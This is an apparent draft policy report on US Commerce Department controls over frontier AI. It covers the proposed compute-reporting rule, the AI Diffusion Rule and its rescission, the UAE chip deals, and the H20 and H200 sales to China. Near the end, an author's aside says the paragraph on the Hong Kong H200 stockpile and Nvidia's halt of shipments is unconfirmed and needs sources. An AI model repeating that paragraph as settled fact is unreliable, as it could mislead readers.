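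This company would have to report the run but probably not the cluster. The cluster threshold is based on peak speed, and 50,000 H100s can perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second, half the threshold. But an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the proposal did not specify which kind to count. A cluster would cross the threshold at about 101,000 H100s if 16-bit operations were counted, or 51,000 if 8-bit operations were. BIS had already solved this problem in its chip rules by using TPP.

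The quarterly dates also left a gap, because a company could start and finish a run between them. If the company planned to start on June 1, it would give notice on April 15, and BIS could send its questions before training began. If it instead decided on April 20 to start at once, it would finish around June 18 and have nothing to file until July 15. Developers usually plan large runs well ahead, so such cases would have been rare with 2024 hardware. Faster chips make them more likely by shortening the runs.

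Even with timely notice, BIS would have learned little about how dangerous a model was, because red-team results exist only once there is a model to test. The proposal also didn't require any particular tests, so a developer that tested thoroughly would have had more to disclose than one that hardly tested.

The threshold was high enough that BIS noted it exceeded the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, at roughly 10²⁵ operations, was well below it, so the threshold would not have covered that model even if an American company had trained it. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models because of the worry that small, specialized models can be dangerous too. A thousand H100s at the same utilization would reach 10²³ operations in about three days, so the lower threshold could have covered far more developers,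 including university laboratories.

### Support and objections

Safety groups supported the proposal and asked BIS to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, recommended broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware (Chaudhry 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, also wanted a voluntary reporting channel for employees and third parties, and a larger role for outside evaluators (*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*). Both groups were trying to fix the rule's dependence on what companies chose to test and disclose. For example, an employee could tell BIS about a worrying result that the company's report played down.

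Critics objected mainly to the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, drew attention to the order's use of a Cold War law meant to secure the nation's defense. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, also acknowledged in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* that the choice had been controversial. Critics had reason to worry about the precedent. If a president can use an emergency-production statute to require permanent safety reports on commercial software, it is hard to say which industries it couldn't be applied to.

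The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that the military and its suppliers were coming to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether they were reliable and secure. It also said the government might need to invest in defenses if adversaries or terrorists could use the models. When it announced the rule, BIS said the reports were vital to ensuring the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". National defense is a good reason to ask how companies protect their model weights, since a stolen model could help an enemy. It is a weaker reason to ask whether a model the military has no plans to buy can copy itself, which is the kind of question safety advocates care about most.

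Reporting also carried a security risk. BIS would have held descriptions of how every leading American developer guarded its model weights, which would have been useful to anyone trying to steal them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

### The companion proposal on foreign cloud customers

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to tell the government whenever a foreign customer rented computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to identify the customer. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's threshold. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities, record how those customers paid and which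 internet addresses they used, and report large training runs through the American provider.

These rules were based on yet another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Biden used an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. In his message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, he called the attacks an "unusual and extraordinary threat", a finding the act requires.

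Such reports would have filled only part of the gap in what is known about Chinese companies' remote access to chips. They would have covered training but not the running of finished models. They would also have missed any run the size of LongCat's and any customer who rented from a foreign company that owned its own chips. The cloud proposal was still on BIS's regulatory agenda in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). BIS later required foreign data centers to check their customers.

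### What happened after the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final reporting rule. Three days later, he told his advisers to identify actions taken under the order that might conflict with his own AI policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The administration could have withdrawn the proposal as part of that review, but there is no clear public sign that it did.

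BIS's regulatory agenda still listed the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This was probably an outdated entry, since the order behind the rule had been revoked almost eight months earlier. A July 2026 summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the rule as pending or withdrawn. But the summary covers rules that affect international trade, and a reporting duty for domestic developers might not qualify. In April 2026, the entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still marked the rule as proposed, but that entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), relied on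 a copy of the text from November 2024.

The proposal therefore seems dormant. BIS has not finalized it or, as far as these records show, formally withdrawn it. Proposed rules don't expire automatically, but this one cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority and took its list of questions from that order. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so another president could order the same reports if Congress keeps the act's information-gathering powers in force. A safety advocate who wanted the reporting duty to survive a change of president would need Congress to write it into law.

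Commerce has since used export law to restrict an American developer. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before the company exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called extending export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. Anthropic took two models offline, and Commerce fully reversed course within weeks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026).

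The letter was a far stronger intervention than a quarterly questionnaire, and it took effect without months of public comment. It worked because a leading AI company has foreign employees and customers. But a license requirement controls who may receive a model, so it does not give BIS regular reports on training plans and test results across the industry, and a developer could still train the next model with American staff.

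Other bodies now receive some comparable information. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives the federal government limited access to frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this oversight as voluntary, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the order prohibits any licensing or preclearance requirement. The European Union and California do require reports. Developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of BIS's threshold, and large developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

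## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier chip controls had covered China and a limited number of other countries. The new rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted close allies and capped what most other countries could receive. It also put the weights of AI models under export control for the first time. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it 18 months later.

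BIS gave broader reasons for this rule than for the 2022 controls. The preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists military and intelligence uses of AI, powerful cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, but not loss of human control over AI. It also warns that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. Those non-experts could live anywhere, whereas in 2022 BIS was concerned about Chinese weapons laboratories.

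### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text of the regulations, which divide the world into three groups that the press called tiers.

The first group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could receive unlimited chips there without a license. They only had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without BIS's permission. BIS had to receive a copy only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

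The third group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would review license applications for these destinations with a presumption that it should deny them.

Every other country was in the second group, where buyers could get a limited number of chips. In all three groups, BIS would look at a buyer's parent company as well as its location, so a Chinese-owned data center in Germany would face the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai.

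### How many chips the second group could buy

BIS set the limits in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which gives these figures:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 100,000 |
| National authorization, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
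| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS put Poland, a NATO member, in the second group. A Polish cloud company that wanted 10,000 H100s would be far over the limit for small orders, so it would need a license. BIS would normally grant one, and the order would use a fifth of Poland's three-year allocation. After five such orders, BIS would start refusing applications. The Polish government could raise the allocation to as much as 100,000 chips by giving Washington assurances.

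Poland could still have ended up with far more chips than that, because only licensed chips counted towards the allocation. Small orders did not count, so ten Polish buyers that each took 1,700 chips a year for three years would have added 51,000, as many as the allocation. Chips that a company received under either of two data center authorizations did not count either.

A national authorization let a company from the first or second group build in one named country, up to the rising limits in the table. A universal authorization let a company based in the first group build anywhere outside the third. Its limits were shares of the company's total computing power. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 outside the first group, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries.

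Microsoft or Amazon could therefore have built a large data center near Warsaw without using any of Poland's allocation. The caps mattered most to local companies that could not meet the security conditions for their own authorization.

### What an authorized data center had to do

Those conditions were demanding. A data center had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could have no windows. The company needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It also had to vet staff who could enter unescorted and exclude anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

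BIS added special protections for the weights of the most advanced models. Companies had to store them on devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that reached them. If a connection was fast enough for the weights to leak out within six months, the company could allow access only through a narrow interface, such as one for sending the model questions. For a terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second.

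Authorized companies would also have had to report the chips at each facility to BIS twice a year. Those with a national authorization would have had to list their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. AGORA's copy of the text suggests measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. A quick enough reply shows that the chip is close to the server.

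Finally, the rule required an authorized company to get BIS's permission before training one of the most advanced closed models in a country outside the first group, or renting out chips so that a company from outside the group could train one. It could fine-tune an existing model without permission if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training. Companies could run finished models for foreign customers freely, unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States.

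### The control on model weights

BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. Exporting them to any country would have required a license, and BIS would have presumed denial if the recipient came from outside the first group. An exception would have let companies from the first group keep weights in their own facilities abroad if the facilities met the main security conditions and were outside the third group. OpenAI, for example, could have stored a model in its own secure data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but could not have given the weights to an Emirati company without a license.

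The control extended to models trained abroad. If a data center outside the United States used chips covered by US rules to train a sufficiently advanced model, BIS treated the weights as a product of those chips. It applied the foreign direct product rule to the weights, as it already did to chips made in foreign factories.

BIS tied the control's lower limit to the progress of open models. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model on common benchmarks. Restricting weights that are no better than those anyone can download would achieve little. But open models were just months behind, so only the newest closed models would have needed a license.

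A developer could also escape the control by publishing a model, because the rule exempted intentional publication. This was consistent with the rest of export law, since BIS's regulations have long left published information alone, but it was odd for anyone worried about misuse. An American company would need a license to give its best model to a well-guarded bank in Brazil, even though it could release the model to the whole world without one.

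The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, 4E091, was far more careful than the letter Commerce sent to Anthropic in June 2026. The rule exempted the permanent employees of companies from the first group and gave companies four months to prepare, while the letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. 4E091 was still in the regulations when Commerce sent the letter, but it was not being enforced.

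### Safety aims and market share

The rule did nothing to slow frontier development everywhere, since American companies could still buy as many chips as they wanted at home.

The Diffusion Rule did much more to preserve an American lead. Smugglers mostly bought chips in countries where they needed no license and then moved them to China. Under the rule, a large order in Malaysia would have needed either a license or an authorized data center. The exception for small orders was the weak point, because it relied on buyers to certify their own totals. BIS would have counted all companies with the same parent as one buyer, but a smuggler who hid the connection between 100 companies could have bought 170,000 H100s a year. That is more than CNAS's median estimate of the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024.

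The security conditions also protected the US lead, since a country that steals a model's weights does not need the chips to train it. They applied only to companies that wanted an authorization or to keep weights abroad, so a developer that kept everything in the United States did not have to meet them.

Safety advocates who want to know who has large amounts of compute would have gained the most from the rule. To show that it kept half of its computing power in the United States, a company would have had to disclose how much it had there, so authorized companies would have had to report their total compute in every country outside the third group, including the United States. The biggest American cloud companies would probably have reported even their domestic clusters in exchange for permission to build abroad, and BIS would not have needed the Defense Production Act to learn about them.

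The rule might also have made an international agreement to limit training easier to enforce. It would have made the most advanced models hard to train outside the first group, so fewer governments would have had to agree. The government could have used the same location checks and chip counts to verify compliance. BIS did not propose such an agreement, and the rule did not limit training inside the first group.

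Two of the conditions are harder to defend on safety grounds. American companies had to keep half of their computing power in the United States, even though Norway and Canada were in the most trusted group. Moving a data center from Norway to Texas doesn't make a model safer, although it makes the model easier for Congress to regulate. Authorized companies also had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment. Chinese equipment can be a security risk, particularly in a network, but the condition would have kept Huawei out of the world's best data centers whether or not a particular chip was dangerous. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries as one of the rule's purposes.

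### The case against the rule

Nvidia and its American competitor AMD argued that the caps could push countries to buy Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule was a message to 120 nations that "they couldn’t necessarily count on us" for AI. Companies like Microsoft could have obtained a universal authorization, so his objection was more about whether foreign customers would trust an American supplier than about permission to build.

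The European Commission objected to what it called "second-tier status" for some EU countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 countries were in the first group. Companies can normally move goods freely within the EU, so the rule would have divided a single market. The Commission said EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk.

The argument that the caps would push buyers toward Chinese chips was weaker in the short run than it sounded. The caps covered 2025 to 2027, and Huawei was already struggling to meet demand in China, so a Polish or Brazilian company that couldn't get enough American chips could not have bought many Chinese ones. If Chinese memory production grows quickly, Huawei could have plenty of chips to sell by 2030, and countries with a grievance against Washington might then buy them. BIS had planned to review the caps every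 year after 2027, so it could have raised them as Huawei's output grew.

The complaint about rank is harder to answer. A country's three-year allocation of 50,000 chips would have filled about 4 percent of Colossus 2, the largest American data center, which seems small for a country the size of Brazil or India. The data center authorizations allowed far more chips, but the simplest way to use them was to let an American company own the building. Governments that wanted to control their own AI infrastructure had good reason to dislike that arrangement, even if they didn't intend to buy from Huawei.

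### The end of the rule

BIS had delayed compliance until May so that companies could prepare and comment, which also gave the new administration time to drop the rule before anyone had to follow it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) dates the announcement to May 12, 2025, and the web version appeared the next day. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and the bureau promised a simpler replacement. According to ABC News, Commerce said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies.

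With the announcement, BIS issued three documents, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists as a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice to industry on preventing diversion, and guidance on Chinese AI chips. The third warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in violation of US export controls, so anyone in any country who used them without BIS's authorization risked breaking US law. The administration had dropped the caps but kept pressing other countries not to use Huawei's chips, and that pressure now applied to far more companies than it would have under the Diffusion Rule.

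Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) described the change as a move from broad licensing to helping companies monitor themselves. Guidance can help exporters recognize suspicious customers, but it does not limit how many chips other customers can buy or require them to tell BIS where the chips are.

However, an announcement cannot rescind a regulation, and BIS did not start the formal process for doing so. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued almost exactly a year after the announcement, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the order not to enforce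 the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect.

Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion while it prepared a new regulation. GAO rejected this because the order was final and applied to everyone. The decision allowed Congress to vote against the order, but it had little practical effect because the President could have vetoed the result. Companies had to decide how far to follow a rule that was still law but that nobody enforced.

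The administration tried to replace the rule, and in late February 2026 Commerce sent a draft to other agencies. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft with quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and disclosure and on-site inspections for medium-sized projects. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

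Commerce insisted that it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous". Yet its draft rule would also have required American approval for chip exports anywhere in the world, according to *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026). The draft's inspections would have been useful to safety advocates as well. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after submitting it. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

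BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule as part of its new controls on remote access to chips, which it released on November 16, 2026 and scheduled for publication on November 19, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rescission also removed 4E091, the only general control on exporting model weights.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

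The long delay caused a problem with Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Before 2025, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to every buyer in the world, which made the separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries redundant. BIS therefore rewrote that provision, and AGORA's copy shows the new version covered only a less powerful class of chips.

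When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the rewritten provision stayed in the regulations. BIS had said exporters could ignore the worldwide requirement, but those who then read the rest of the text would not have found the old requirement for H100s going to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. This is probably how the doubt arose.

BIS held that the earlier requirements had applied all along. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that the May 2025 announcement had already said the administration would enforce the license requirements that came before the Diffusion Rule. BIS repeated the point to exporters in May 2026, as Miller Chevalier (2026) noted. In November it told companies that had broken the requirement on Chinese-owned buyers to report themselves, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*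 (2026).

In BIS's reading, the requirement never lapsed, but an exporter accused of a violation could have pointed out that the printed regulations no longer contained it. BIS could have avoided this argument by issuing a short regulation in May 2025 to restore the old text.

### Chip deals with the Gulf states

The administration negotiated with individual countries instead of setting a general rule. The UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips. Tom's Hardware reported that export licenses for Nvidia and its smaller competitor Cerebras required the two countries to spend a dollar on AI infrastructure in America for every dollar they spent on it at home. In March 2026, Commerce said officials were discussing whether to formalize this approach.

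The UAE's agreement dates from May 2025, the same month as the announcement about the Diffusion Rule. In July 2026, BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, a set of close partners that face fewer export restrictions. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* reports that the UAE is the only member that does not belong to the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that BIS said the UAE had earned its status through decades of cooperation against Iran, including help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. BIS also cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion.

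The new status does not free every buyer in the UAE from licensing. Mondaq lists those that can now receive advanced AI chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
- G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its cloud business Core42, for 270 days
- other UAE companies that BIS approves after reviewing their compliance record and US security interests

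Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE would have been in the second group. G42 could have applied for a national authorization, which would have allowed it up to 320,000 H100s by 2027 if it met the security conditions and reported its chips and customers. Each American company with a universal authorization could have put at most 7 percent of its computing power there. The new exemption depends on who the buyer is, and an exempt buyer doesn't file a license application stating how many chips it wants or what they are for. BIS can still refuse to approve a company, so it has some power to ask questions before approving one.

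The investment terms work against anyone who wants frontier development to slow down, because every data center in Abu Dhabi helps pay for another in the United States. But they support the American lead in computing power, provided the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* describes the July rule as consistent with the 2025 agreement, in which the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments.

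Deals of this kind could in principle include safety terms. A government that wants hundreds of thousands of chips might well agree to inspections of its data centers or a limit on training runs, and the United States could ask for these without a new statute. The published terms cover investment, diversion and security cooperation. BIS will have another chance to ask for safety terms in April 2027, when the 270 days end and G42 and Core42 must either qualify as American companies or apply to stay on the list.

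## The H20 and H200 decisions and the influence of chip companies

While bargaining with the Gulf states, the Trump administration also changed its mind about what Nvidia could sell to China. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December approved the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic performance. By November 2026 few H200s had reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing was limiting imports. A control adopted for safety reasons would face the same pressures from companies and trade negotiators that ended these two controls.

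### The H20 and the 15 percent share

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell H20s in China, according to Nvidia (2025). The requirement applied to certain companies' chips, so it covered the H20 even though Nvidia had designed the chip to stay under the published thresholds. Mobile World Live reported that officials said the H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

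Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and the requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. Nvidia first expected a loss of about $5.5 billion, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported. The final charge, for unsold chips and purchase commitments, was $4.5 billion.

The policy lasted about three months. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. The same month, the administration reversed its H20 policy, as former National Security Council official David Feith told the Senate (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*). Fortune (2025) described the reversal as part of a trade truce with China.

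Officials also told Nvidia that they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. AMD faced the same arrangement for its own China chip. In a stock market filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, and warned that such a request could expose the company to lawsuits.

The legal basis for taking 15 percent of the price was weak. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and ECRA forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The government could have argued that chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan are not exported from a state, or that Nvidia was paying voluntarily, though a payment is hardly voluntary if the government can refuse the license. ECRA also allows controls only to further its listed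 objectives, which don't include raising revenue, and the payment did nothing about the supercomputers that had worried officials in April.

The deal produced little revenue to share. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter. But Chinese officials told companies to stop buying them over security concerns, and Nvidia halted production with about 700,000 chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia later put its H20 revenue under the new licenses at about $60 million, which would make the government's share about $9 million.

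### The H200 and the January rule

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. BIS issued the implementing rule on January 13, 2026. ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirement for public comment, so outsiders had no formal chance to object before the rule took effect.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The table compares those limits with Nvidia's published specifications. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20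 billion* (2026). The table uses the Rubin specifications that Nvidia announced in January 2026.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6.5 |
| Rubin | About 140,000 | 22 |

AMD's MI325X, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,800, fits just under the limit. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic but only 1.2 times as fast at reading memory. Allowing H200 sales therefore helps Chinese companies much more with training new models than with running existing ones. Rubin is about nine times as fast as the H200 at arithmetic, so the approval still left Chinese buyers well behind American ones in performance per chip.

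To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to make nine certifications:

- It has told BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, what their specifications are, and why any of these have changed.
- The exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP exported to China will be no more than half the total shipped to American customers for the same product.
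- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no such user or company on the Entity List will have remote access to them.
- The buyer has described how it screens its own customers.
- The exporter has listed any remote users based in, or owned from, China and seven other countries.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
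- The exporter has described the buyer's physical security.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment, which it can do by sampling, to confirm the chips' specifications.

Even then, BIS and the other departments can refuse the license.

The 50 percent limit is looser than it sounds, because it is based on all American sales since the product was launched. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China at once, even if American customers had since moved on to newer chips. Each product has its own limit, and BIS did not limit China's total compute.

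The certifications give BIS some information that safety advocates want, namely a known owner and a list of remote users for each licensed H200, which it lacks for smuggled ones. The condition on weights is also a useful precedent because it extends the terms of a chip license to the models trained on the chips. Read literally, it would stop a customer of a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model, because anyone could then download the weights. BIS may not read it that way, given its usual exemption for published information.

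But BIS did not ask buyers to report large training runs or test the resulting models for dangerous abilities. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports a limit of 75,000 chips for approved buyers. At 40 percent utilization, that many H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days, and BIS had proposed in 2024 that American companies report any training run of that size.

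### The 25 percent tariff

The administration found a firmer legal basis for its share of H200 sales. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, while chips shipped directly from another country still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States for testing before they can go to China. On January 14 Trump used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security, to impose a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they arrive (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*).

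The H200 charge is set out in a published proclamation, whereas the H20 arrangement had no published legal text. The charge is formally a tax on imports, but the proclamation exempts imports that support the US technology supply chain, so it falls largely on chips that are only passing through the United States. A critic could still call it an export tax.

According to Engadget, the detour through American territory also reportedly made Chinese officials fear that H200s sold to their companies would contain hidden vulnerabilities.

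### What reached China

Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China by mid-February 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). On February 24, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By May, Commerce had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

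Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He did not give a number. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all.

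Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this total may include chips other than the H200.

Most H200s bound for China seem to have stopped at Hong Kong. In November about 600,000 were in storage there because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relied on two unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the stored chips had licenses, Beijing was the only government still blocking them.

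These figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. CNA's report implies that an eight-chip H200 server sold for about $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, or more than $37,000 per chip. Either Nvidia did not record most of the stockpile as licensed sales that quarter, or the stockpile was much smaller than the sources said.

On November 17, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress did not say why.

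(I haven't been able to confirm these events, so this paragraph needs sources before it goes in the report.)

### How chip companies influence the bureau

Huang had lobbied for months before the January rule, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Straits Times attributed Trump's approval of the H200 partly to his strong personal relationship with Huang. In May 2026, Huang flew with Trump to Beijing for a summit with President Xi Jinping. This kind of access can bypass the committees that normally argue over licenses. A Defense Department official can object to one shipment of servers, but has much less leverage once the President has announced that sales will go ahead.

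Despite its access, Nvidia never got the administration to agree to its request to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. Its persistence is understandable because customers headquartered in China provided 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2026. That share fell to 7 percent a year later, mainly because sales elsewhere grew quickly (Nvidia (2026)). The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales was only about 2 percent of the following quarter's revenue, which Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) puts at $115.8 billion. Losing the China business would now hurt Nvidia much less than in 2025.

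The government also has a financial reason to keep approving exports. A 25 percent charge on $2.4 billion in sales would bring in about $600 million, though the money does not go to BIS. Congress raised the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026 by $44 million, or 23 percent, to roughly $235 million, so one quarter's sales could yield more than twice the bureau's annual budget.

Companies can also appeal in public to ECRA's concern for American competitiveness, and officials defended the H200 sales in similar terms. Kessler told Congress that the bureau's mission was to safeguard "the crown jewels of the American economy" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). When BIS announced the January rule, he said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). Trump's reasons for the sales were jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according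 to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

BIS also relies on companies for technical advice and data. Its technical advisory committees, which include industry representatives, advise it on how to set and administer controls. The January rule does not mention their advice, but it depends heavily on information from the exporter. Nvidia certifies how many chips it has shipped in the United States, whether American customers are waiting, and whether production for China uses scarce factory capacity. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications, and it expected about 100 more applications a year.

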